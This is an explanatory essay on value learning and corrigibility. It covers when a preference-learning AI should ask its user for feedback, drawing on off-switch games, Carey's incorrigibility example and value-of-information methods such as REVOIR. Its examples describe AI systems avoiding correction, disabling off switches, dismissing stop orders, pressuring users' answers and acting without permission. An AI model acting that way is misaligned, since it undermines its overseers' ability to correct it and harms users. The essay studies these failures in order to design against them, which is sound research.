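# When a value-learning AI should ask its user for feedback, and what it should do when the user cannot answer

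## The problem: a learner whose picture of its user goes out of date

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research on systems that work out what a person wants and then act on it. People can't write down their wishes completely enough for a machine to follow, so the machine has to learn them from what people do and say. Such a system, here called a learner, has a preference model, which is its current estimate of what its user wants, with some measure of uncertainty if the designers built one in. This model can go stale, meaning that it fits the user well at first but badly later because she or the world around her has changed.

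Suppose a learner manages the belongings of a user who would sell her car for 20,000 dollars. Buyers offer only 12,000, so the learner keeps it. Her price is higher because she couldn't replace the car for 12,000, perhaps because it belonged to her father. Overnight the dollar loses nine-tenths of its purchasing power, and by early morning, while the user is still asleep, bids reach 120,000. The learner compares this with the 20,000 in its preference model, sells the car, and records a gain of 100,000. But 120,000 dollars now buys only what 12,000 bought the day before. The user valued the car at 20,000 of those earlier dollars, so she has lost the equivalent of 8,000.

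The dollar need not fall so far for this to happen. Let $p$ be what a dollar buys now as a fraction of what it bought yesterday, and suppose the car's price rises in line with other prices. Bids are then $12{,}000/p$, and the learner sells once they exceed 20,000, which happens when $p$ drops below 0.6. The user loses 8,000 old dollars however far $p$ falls below that, but the gain the learner calculates grows from 4,000 at $p = 0.5$ to 100,000 at $p = 0.1$ and well over a million at $p = 0.01$. The calculated gain therefore doesn't indicate how much harm the sale does. At $p = 0.1$ the learner would also sell anything else the user valued at less than ten times its old market price, which for most people is nearly everything they own.

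The figure of 20,000 was correct when the learner formed it, but it combined how much she cares about the car with what a dollar could buy, and what a dollar could buy changed overnight while her attachment to the car stayed the same.

### How a learner infers what someone wants

One way to build a preference model is to watch what the user does and look for preferences that would explain it. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome or action is, and searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse method uses the user's observed behaviour to search for the reward function.

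People pursue their aims imperfectly, which makes those aims harder to infer. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with his host's summary that a system can't figure out what people are trying to do without also figuring out how they are trying to do it. His example was hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give the future less weight than any sensible plan would justify. A learner that ignores this tendency will conclude that a user who skips the dentist doesn't care about her teeth.

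Another method asks the user to compare two options, or two short stretches of behaviour, and say which she prefers. The usual assumption is that she picks the better one more often the bigger the gap between them. If option A has total reward $R_A$ and option B has $R_B$, she picks A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

She picks A half the time when there is no gap, about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. The learner collects her answers and adjusts its reward numbers until those answers are as likely as possible under this pattern.

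The learner can use corrections in the same way. A user who cancels the restaurant the learner booked and books another has in effect compared the two. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues base a research programme on learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it. If the system keeps optimising after it has stopped learning, the reward function can go out of date.

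The car faces a further difficulty because people's choices depend on both what they want now and what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

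Marklund and colleagues then prove that the standard comparison method can get this wrong systematically. They suppose that a person judges a stretch of behaviour by the rewards along it plus the value of where it ends, meaning all the good she expects to follow from that point. The standard method leaves out that value. If it is given unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same starting point, and those comparisons connect every situation to every other, it learns a reward function equal to the person's value function plus a constant. It therefore treats the worth of a means as if it were the worth of an end. With longer stretches, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

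Their example of the resulting damage has three states: an ordinary state with reward 0, an unpleasant but necessary stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state and usually waits there a long time before it can try again. Suppose the learned reward function gives the stepping stone a small positive reward, $M/20$. If $M = 100$ and the average wait is 1,000 steps, staying on the stepping stone forever scores 5 per step by the learned function, while going on to the goal scores about 0.1 per step because of the long wait. So the agent stays on the stepping stone, where the person's real reward function gives it −1 at every step, the worst average possible.

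The world in that example doesn't change, and Marklund and colleagues don't study what happens when it does. But the example extends easily to the devalued dollar. The value of holding money depends on what money can buy, so that value changes with prices even if the user's ends stay the same. A learner that has recorded the old value as "reward" has no reason to revise it when prices change.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

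AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed in an October 2015 essay that people who talk about a system that "learns what I want" can mean projects of very different scope.

In the most ambitious version of value learning, the system tries to learn everything the user ultimately cares about, well enough to judge situations nobody has met. That includes how to weigh her own welfare against other people's, which creatures matter, and what to make of technologies not yet invented. Christiano thought it unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power, since people's answers to much simpler questions are often inconsistent. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah treats the project as an attempt to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system, and for that purpose he allows hopelessly impractical schemes, including arbitrarily many queries to a human. With a real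 user, however, each query imposes a burden that the system has to take into account.

Narrow value learning is less ambitious. The learner picks up its user's present subgoals and her instrumental values, meaning what she values as a means to something else, as people value money for what it buys. Christiano considered this approach much more tractable and argued that it could go further than it first appears. Some instrumental goals are very general, such as staying in effective control of one's AI systems, acquiring resources, and understanding the world better. A learner with a robust grasp of these goals could pursue them with great ingenuity and leave the resulting resources under human control, without first having to settle population ethics. It could also keep gathering data and querying its user as circumstances changed, if she preferred that.

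A drawback of the narrow approach is that what it learns can go out of date. An ambitious learner that succeeded would know what the user wanted money for, so it could recalculate the worth of a dollar after the crash. A narrow learner may know only the exchange rate between dollars and cars that her past choices implied. How quickly such knowledge goes out of date depends on how general it is. "She wants to stay in control of her affairs" will probably stay true whatever happens to the currency, while "she would take 20,000 dollars for the car" might be false by the next morning.

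### What Dai asked and what Shah answered

Christiano's essay reappeared in January 2019 in Shah's sequence of posts on value learning. In the comments, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised the devaluation problem with Shah. Dai wrote that he would stop valuing US dollars if he could no longer buy things with them, and asked how the learner would know when that had happened. The figures for the car are an illustration of his worry.

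Shah replied that, by default, the learner doesn't continue to do what its user wants. He said someone has to actively make sure that it does, and he knew of no literature on the subject.

Dai asked who that someone was. Must the user foresee that a devaluation will lead the AI to sell her other possessions for dollars, and supply new training data before it does? Or can the AI be expected to know when to ask? If so, what should it do while she is asleep and can't answer? Shah said that the user would have to provide the data, but he hoped she wouldn't have to know when. He thought it quite possible that the system could figure that out.

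Shah questioned the premise of the sleeping user case. He expected something more like a slight shift in the user's priorities than a sudden change that made the old reward function catastrophic. The learner would have to take the shift into account at some point, or its errors would compound, but not immediately. Until then it could carry on as before, and where it was unsure it could preserve option value by keeping choices open until it knew more. He hoped designers wouldn't need to program this in, because it would follow from trying to help.

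Dai doubted the last part. He argued that option value looks simple to people because they know their ultimate goals and can see which choices those goals might need. A narrow learner doesn't have those goals. It would be like someone memorising a big multiplication table without the concept of multiplication, and it would go wrong on entries it hadn't seen. Shah answered that he saw keeping options open as a good policy for anyone who wants to help a person and is unsure what she wants, not as one more item for the learner to memorise. He conceded that a learner with a short enough horizon might do better by acting on the most likely goal, and he asked Dai to take most of what he had said as speculation. The car example has a more basic obstacle, because the learner there is already sure what its user wants.

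Their deeper disagreement was about how much a narrow learner can understand. Dai contrasted a learner that keeps a list of useful resources, each with a value per gram under conditions it has already seen, with one that has a general concept of resources and can work out what counts as one in a new environment. The list is easy to learn but generalises badly. The concept would cope with a currency crash, but Dai didn't see how a system could assign values to things in a new situation without at least a rough idea of what they were ultimately for. Shah had the broader learner in mind, and expected it to have picked up some idea of people's ultimate values, such as that they don't want to die and would rather be happy than suffer, without being able to turn this into a function to maximise. This makes his optimism easier to follow, but the system he was defending knows a good deal more than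 the one Dai was worried about.

They were also talking about different kinds of change. In Dai's example the world changes but the user's priorities don't, while in Shah's reply the priorities themselves drift. The speed of the change matters at least as much as the kind. If prices rise by 10% a year instead of tenfold overnight, bids for the car don't pass 20,000 until the sixth year, and any conversation about money in the first five years would correct the learner. Shah's answer is reasonable when change is that slow, but much less useful when the whole change happens between two conversations.

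### A car without sensors

Later the same month Shah argued for feedback in general with a comparison from control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. A programmer could in principle make a car with no sensors drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles, but would need to predict the exact weather, the movements of every other car, the friction along every stretch of road and the precise effect of each turn of the wheel. In practice small errors would compound until the car left the road. Sensors make the task far easier, because the car only has to detect that it is drifting and steer back.

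A learner uses information from people about what they want to keep up with changes in their values as new environments and technologies arrive, much as a self-driving car uses sensors to respond to wind and traffic. Shah concluded that a system that acts on its own for a long time (he suggested thinking in centuries) and has only narrow value learning must have some feedback mechanism to keep it on track. The feedback need not be explicit questions every few minutes.

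Shah pointed out that the comparison breaks down because a driver knows where Los Angeles is, whereas people are often still finding out what they want, so their feedback can be wrong. A learner may also have reason to switch off its feedback, since any later change to its reward function looks like a loss when judged by the current one.

Two more differences matter for the car sale. First, control theorists can guarantee that some feedback controllers will reach their goal even against hostile forces, but only if those forces are bounded in size. Shah's expectation of slow shifts sets a similar bound for the learner, and an overnight crash exceeds it. Second, a car can read its sensors many times a second, but a learner can't question its user that often, because the user has other things to do, finds questions tiresome, and sleeps for a third of the day.

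A designer therefore has to decide when a learner should ask for feedback, given that every question burdens the user and nothing in an outdated model shows that it is outdated. The designer also has to decide whether the user or the learner is responsible for starting the conversation. The user may know that the dollar has crashed but not what the learner will do about it, while the learner has access to its own plans but may have no evidence that anything has changed. Finally, the designer has to decide what the learner should do when the user can't answer, for example when it has a bid of 120,000 dollars to consider at four in the morning and nobody is awake to ask.

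## Build a learner that wants to be corrected

As Shah warned, a learner that maximises its current reward function has a reason to switch off its feedback. Designers therefore need to make the user's answers useful to the learner before they decide when it should ask.

### A robot that takes the long way round

Christiano used a delivery robot to illustrate the problem in an essay on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. The robot is 60% sure that the user wants a parcel at home and 40% sure that she wants it at the office. Delivering it to the right place earns a reward of 1, and delivering it to the wrong place earns 0. The robot picks the more likely reward function, "home", and sets off. One route passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch. If she sees the robot heading for her house and wants the parcel at the office, she will say so, and the robot will understand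 her.

The robot's current reward function scores a delivery to the house at 1 and a delivery to the office at 0. If the robot meets nobody, it is certain to deliver to the house. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user redirects it to the office, so its expected score falls to 0.6. It would therefore accept a detour around her that lowers its score by up to 0.4. Suppose a detour lowers the score by 0.3. The robot expects 0.7 with the detour and 0.6 without it, so it takes the detour. The user's expected score is then 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, because there is a 40% chance that she wanted the delivery to go to the office. It would have been 1 if the robot had passed her table.

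Cruder designs don't fix this. A robot that ignores what the user says will keep going to the house while she protests, and if she might switch it off, it has the same reason to avoid her. A robot that doesn't foresee its own changes of mind won't avoid her, but it won't look for her either. Christiano noted that such a robot can end up going in circles.

Christiano proposed two repairs. In the first, the robot learns the user's preferences about how it acts as well as about the outcome. If asked whether the robot should avoid her to escape correction, she would predictably say no, and the robot can learn this just as it learns where parcels go. This preference works more like an instruction than a value, since she doesn't care deeply about the robot's route. The robot still asks useful questions, because she thinks it should. Christiano considered this approach somewhat ad hoc but easy to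 use in systems with limited memory and approximate inference. However, the robot must predict what she would say about each new way of avoiding her, and those predictions can become outdated like any other part of its preference model.

The second repair gives the robot a fixed goal from the start, "deliver the parcel where the user wants it". The robot doesn't know where that is, and its observations change its beliefs about the place without changing the goal. Formally, the robot begins with a joint probability distribution over her possible reward functions and everything it might observe. It then values each plan by the reward it expects given all its observations, including those still to come. If it counts only past observations, it goes back to avoiding her. If it also counts future ones, going straight home is worth 0.6 and passing the restaurant is worth 1, so the robot would give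 up as much as 0.4 in reward to meet her.

But her answer must serve as evidence about the goal, not define it. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a comment on the same example, points out that if the goal is whatever she says when asked, and trips to the office use more energy, the robot gains by pressuring her to say "home".

Christiano thought that both repairs could work and that at least one was necessary. He found the second more attractive but philosophically harder, because in realistic cases the robot can't compute the probabilities that repair requires.

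### Waiting for permission

The second repair is the idea behind assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a_H$ and $a_R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ represents what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a prior, a probability distribution over $\theta$. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

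*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this set-up to study when a robot would let a human turn it off. The robot is considering an act worth $U$ to the user, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the act or switch the robot off.

Suppose the act is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, so a robot on its own would do better to switch itself off. But a rational user allows the act only when it is good for her, so waiting for her decision yields 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.6.

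Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational user is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of them is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,\Pr(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term is the good the robot forgoes by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it risks by acting without asking. Here they are 0.6 and 0.8, so $\Delta$ is 0.6. $\Delta$ stays positive as long as the robot gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad. A robot that is 95% sure of the +1 still prefers to wait, but only by 0.1, since waiting is worth 0.95 and acting is worth 0.85.

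### When the user errs or is away

That narrow margin matters because real users make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth $0.6 - 1.4e$ in the first example. It remains the best choice until she is wrong 43% of the time. When the robot is more confident, waiting stops being the best choice at a much lower error rate.

| Chance that the act is bad | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting for a user who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops being best |
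|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a kinder model, in which the user errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the act with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable user. With $\beta = 1$ she allows the good act 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting in the first example is worth 0.34. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting becomes

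$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how sharply her willingness to allow the act rises with its worth, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better to wait when it is unsure and the user is discerning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

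An absent user is a more extreme case, since the robot learns nothing about the act from silence. Waiting is worth 0, the same as switching off, if silence means refusal, and −0.2, the same as acting, if it means consent. The robot therefore gains nothing by waiting for somebody who certainly won't reply. If she might reply, and silence means refusal, the robot in the first example should still wait, because even a small chance of an answer makes waiting worth more than switching off. The robot that is 95% sure should wait only if the chance of a reply is above 89%.

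The learner with the car is in the bottom row of the table. Its preference model leaves no doubt that selling for 120,000 dollars is good, so the user's permission has no value to it. It will sell without permission if there is any chance that she will sleep until the bid expires.

Designers can't solve this by making the learner as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the learner is most useful when its uncertainty matches what its evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty gives it more reason to wait but makes its work less valuable, and that value falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

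### When the learner has nothing left to learn

In this game, the learner's only reason to defer is that it might learn something from the user's answer. AI safety researchers call the resulting objection the problem of fully updated deference. Once a learner has taken in all the evidence it expects to be useful, it has no further reason to let anyone correct it. This can happen even while the learner is uncertain, as long as it expects that the user's answer wouldn't improve its choice.

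Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which is that the user is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, such as her email, it might disable its off switch, read the email, and then decide. In the first example, doing this is worth 0.6 if the email shows what she wants, while waiting for a user who errs one time in ten is worth 0.46.

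One natural reply is that a learner which really has learned everything should overrule a mistaken user. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and chooses whether to follow it. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the human's preferences, does at least as well in expectation as one that follows every order, and strictly better unless the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

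The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct, but Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with incorrect models. Each action had ten features, and the robot had to learn how much the human cared about each. When they left some features out of the robot's model, it became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient but still eventually got the full benefit of acting on its own judgment. So a designer who isn't sure what matters to the user should include too many features rather than too few.

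The learner with the car lacked a feature for what a dollar buys. If its designers had included one, the learner would still have learned very little from years of stable prices about how the user responds to a change in purchasing power. A learner that tracked its uncertainty would then have been unsure just when the dollar crashed.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks, for each one, whether a model fitted to that order alone would have chosen the same action. A model with a full set of features nearly always would, so frequent mismatches mean that something is missing and the robot should stay obedient. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the untested version when features were missing and just as well when none were. But because the trial comes at the beginning, a learner can pass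 it while prices are stable and the missing feature doesn't yet affect any order, and then be free to overrule its user on the night that prices change.

### Errors that no answer can correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a mistake in a learner's starting assumptions can make it completely unwilling to be corrected. In his game, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky path is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the user and a safe path is worth 1. In one game out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot computes the risky path as $2 + 52\theta$. The risky path then looks better for both values of $\theta$, so nothing the robot could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice. The robot also assumes that people occasionally give random orders, so it can dismiss an order to stop as one of these.

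The sign error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of games, and the user loses 50 in each. This contributes an average loss of 2.5 per game, which the other 95% can't make up for because no game is worth more than 2. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, the user can order the safe path, shut down any robot that goes the other way, and earn 0.9 on average. Hard-coded obedience also fails if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward made the non-faulty robot shut down as well. A reward equal to what the robot gave up by shutting down worked when avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the robot slightly better off.

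Carey says a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. This is probably the more important case for a learner that goes out of date. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by the weight of new evidence, so if the learner's prior gives zero probability to the dollar losing its value, that probability stays at zero whatever the user says. The learner has to explain her protest some other way, for instance as a mistake.

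Milli and colleagues' trial period doesn't catch every such error either. Carey imagines a robot that gives a good action and a bad one the same label. Each time the user chooses the good action, the robot counts a successful prediction, so it passes the trial and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

Carey's own proposal is a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. Even if the system's reward function or prior is wrong, the rest of the system would need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage it. Carey thought this feasible within an assistance game but didn't build it. Another approach makes deference independent of the learner's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Nayebi's work from the same year meets formal criteria for accepting correction by using lexicographic utilities,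 which rank goals so strictly that no amount of a lower one makes up for a loss in a higher one. Such a learner would have a reason to accept correction even after it had stopped learning, which would address the objection about fully updated deference.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions a deeper assumption, that the user has a utility function at all. An assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function she has, but not about whether she has one, and her values may not reduce to a common scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that learners should allow for incomplete preferences, where the user neither ranks one option above another nor considers them equally good. Her preferences about the car that belonged to her father could easily be incomplete in this way.

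### When the learner knows more than the user

The original off-switch game also assumes that the user knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is written for. Code that matches the system is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Code for the new version crashes the old one, for a payoff of −5, while code for the old version fails harmlessly on the new one, for a payoff of −1. All four combinations are equally likely.

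If the assistant always waits for permission, the user has to decide from her version alone. She refuses on the old system and agrees on the new one, for an average utility of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the average rises to 7/4. So an assistant that shares her goals can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational user. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision, which would raise the average in this example to 2. But giving the user more information, or a limited channel to the assistant, can make the best assistant defer less.

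A bare request for permission can fail for a similar reason. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way, so the grab has an expected value of −840. The operator on the floor can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and a 70% chance of a safe grab worth 430, for an expected value of +49, so she would approve the grab if the robot asked. Since asking wouldn't change the outcome and carries a penalty of 100, the robot makes the grab without asking, and the load falls.

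If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator treats the question as a warning and stops the grab. Tong puts the average gain from this understanding at 96 per round, allowing for the robot's doubt about what kind of operator it has. A learner that asks about everything would lose this gain, because the operator could no longer infer from a question that something is wrong.

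The learner can also misread what the user is trying to tell it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who finish a block structure by adding one block each. One design needs both blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first design and puts her block at the side. A robot that reads this move literally finds that it fits either design. If the robot initially gave her design probability $b$, it now gives it at most $2b/(1+b)$, which is below one half when $b$ is under a third. In that case, the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong structure. They would also end up with the wrong structure if she put her block on top, so no move of hers can correct the robot.

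A robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal assumes that someone who wanted the second design would have put her block on top, so it infers the first design for any $b$ above zero. Critics have worried that such a robot reads too much into the actions of people who aren't signalling anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it is at least more responsive to what the user does. Their guarantee covers only tasks where every goal has its own signal and signalling leaves the user no worse off.

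Solving an assistance game exactly generally requires planning over every belief the robot might come to hold, which takes too much computation for most real tasks. *The Oversight Game* credits AssistanceZero, another 2025 system, as the first approach that scales. It helps a player in the building game Minecraft when the player could have any of more than $10^{400}$ goals.

Milli and colleagues, Carey, and Tong all model the user's preferences as fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets them differ from round to round, but its assistant sees the reward for its action after every round. The learner that sells the car at four in the morning doesn't see its reward before the user wakes up.

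## Decide whether a question is worth its cost

A learner that gains from its user's answers still shouldn't ask about everything, because every question takes some of her time and holds up the work. Since the 1960s decision theorists have had a measure for this, the value of information, which is how much better the learner expects to act after an answer than without it, before the cost of asking. If $U(a)$ is the worth of an act $a$ to the user, then

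$$\text{VoI} = E_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a E[U(a)\mid\text{answer}]\Big] - \max_a E[U(a)]$$

Here $\max_a E[U(a)]$ is the expected utility of the learner's best act if it doesn't ask. To find the expected utility if it does ask, the learner works out the expected utility of its best act after each answer the user might give, then averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Christiano's delivery robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the right destination is the house and a 40% chance that it is the office. A correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the robot expects 0.6 if it goes to the house without asking, and 1 if it asks and the user always names the right place. A perfect answer is therefore worth 0.4, and the robot should ask if the question costs less than that.

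Users sometimes ignore questions or answer them wrongly. Suppose the user replies with probability $p$, and her replies name the right place with probability $q$. If she doesn't reply, the robot goes to the house, and its expected reward is still 0.6. If she replies and the robot follows her answer, its expected reward is $q$. Asking therefore adds $p(q - 0.6)$, and the robot should ask when the cost is below that figure. For a user who replies half the time and is right in nine of ten replies, the cost must be below 0.15.

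The user's answer is useful only if $q$ is above 0.6. Below that, following her answer would send the robot to the wrong place more often than following its own guess, so it would go to the house whatever she said.

The learner makes this calculation with its own beliefs, which may be wrong. The learner with the car has no doubt about the sale, so it calculates that asking is worth nothing. If it instead assigned a 1% probability to the dollar having lost nine-tenths of its purchasing power overnight, a correct answer would change its decision only in that case. Refusing the sale would then save the user 8,000 dollars, measured at the dollar's old value, so asking would be worth 1% of that, or 80 dollars. That is enough to justify a text message, but perhaps not a phone call that wakes the user.

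### What an interruption costs

The delivery robot's limit of 0.15 has to cover the delay as well as the interruption. Suppose interrupting the user uses 0.05 of that limit and each minute of waiting uses 0.01. A robot that always waited ten minutes for a reply would use the whole 0.15. Once the robot has asked, it can no longer avoid the interruption, so it only needs to weigh the next minute's delay against the chance of a reply in that minute. A reply is worth 0.3, so waiting another minute is worthwhile as long as that chance is above one in thirty.

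*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and helped her add meetings to her calendar. LookOut used the words of each message to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in the appointment, ask whether she wanted that, or do nothing.

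Horvitz gave each option one utility for when the user wants the service and another for when she doesn't. If $p_G$ is the probability that she wants it, the expected utility of acting is

$$p_G\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1 - p_G)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

and the formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same shape. Each one is a straight line when plotted against $p_G$, and the program picks whichever line is highest. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

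| | She wants the service | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing when $p_G$ is below 30%, ask when it is between 30% and 87.5%, and act when it is higher. If LookOut can't ask, it should act whenever $p_G$ is above 56%.

The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If she is busy and an unwanted question scores only 0.5, the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 42% and 83%. The program then does nothing in some cases where it would have asked, and acts without asking in others. A designer who lowers the score for unwanted questions to protect a busy user should check how often this makes the program act without asking. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted act also does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back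 up.

He also found that a question's timing affects how much it burdens the user. He recorded how long people spent on a message before opening their calendars, and found that the time rose with the message's length and then levelled off. LookOut delayed its offers of help to match. When it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it could open the calendar at the right week and leave the rest to the user. Such partial help is often better than a question because the user can finish the job without answering anything.

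LookOut had only one question to consider, so its designers or users could supply the utilities or set the thresholds by hand. A learner that generates its own questions has to work out what each one is worth.

### Answers that change nothing

Choosing the question that removes the most uncertainty is common, but it can select a question whose answer wouldn't change what the AI does. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know where to take the parcel or which of eight equally likely presents is inside. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Asking what is inside would remove three bits, while asking where to take the parcel would remove 0.97. This method would therefore choose to ask about the present, but the answer has no value for the delivery because the robot will drive to the same place whatever the present is.

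An answer can be relevant to a decision without changing it. If the robot is 90% sure that the house is the right destination and the user is right 85% of the time, hearing "office" lowers the robot's confidence to 61%, so it still goes to the house.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a question's value of information exactly equals the uncertainty it is expected to remove if questions are free and the task's reward is replaced with the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to what the user really wants. An assistant that minimises uncertainty therefore behaves as if its job were to be sure of what the user wants, and it may keep asking long after the answers have stopped improving its work.

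They also prove that a free answer can't make the assistant's best act worse on average, judged by its own beliefs, and that it adds nothing if the assistant would act the same way whatever the answer. The proof assumes that asking doesn't change the available acts or their worth. That assumption fails if a bid expires while the assistant waits for a reply, and the assistant has to count the lost sale as a cost of asking.

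### REVOIR step by step

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR, which makes the calculation in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind chatbots, for every part of the work. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. REVOIR then does the following:

1. It prompts the model for five different things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The model rates from 0 to 10 how well each guess fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR scales the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
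2. It drafts an answer, rates the draft against each guess, and averages the ratings by weight. This is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts five possible questions. For each question it takes the guesses in turn, simulates the reply of a user who meant that, updates the weights, and drafts and rates a new answer. The average rating, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
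4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now. After the user replies, it starts again from the first step.

A user who gets the wrong answer often says so, and her correction gives the assistant the same kind of information as a reply to a question. Earlier work on clarifying questions mostly left this out, because it assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant answers. REVOIR can include corrections when it calculates the value of acting, by adding the chance of a correction multiplied by the value of trying again. It estimates that chance as 1 minus the weight it gives its most likely guess.

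Suppose the delivery robot's user will correct a wrong delivery, the robot then gets it right, and a question and a correction each take her effort $c$. Asking first is worth $1 - c$. Going straight to the house is worth $1 - 0.4c$, because she has to correct the robot only 40% of the time, so acting first is better however small $c$ is. If a wrong delivery also does damage $h$, acting first is worth $1 - 0.4(c + h)$, and asking is better once $h$ is more than $1.5c$. The damage is close to zero for a question about a film, but it can be very large when the learner sells a car, since the user can't correct the sale once the buyer has driven away.

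### How well it did

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. A second language model played the user, and a third program rated the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answering at once scored 0.49, while an assistant that had already seen the correct answer and restated it in its own words scored 0.62. The useful range is therefore narrow, at only 0.13 points.

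REVOIR scored 0.54 with about two questions and 0.55 when a larger budget let it ask between five and six. REIGN, a version of the same system that values questions by the uncertainty they remove, asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. A system that asked until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level scored 0.52 with about four questions.

A version of ReAct scored higher than REVOIR and every other method tested. ReAct, a standard method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step, scored 0.54 with about four questions. Running it twenty times, using a vote across the runs to decide whether to ask, and picking the best result raised the score to 0.56, but this meant processing more than three times as much text as REVOIR did at its maximum.

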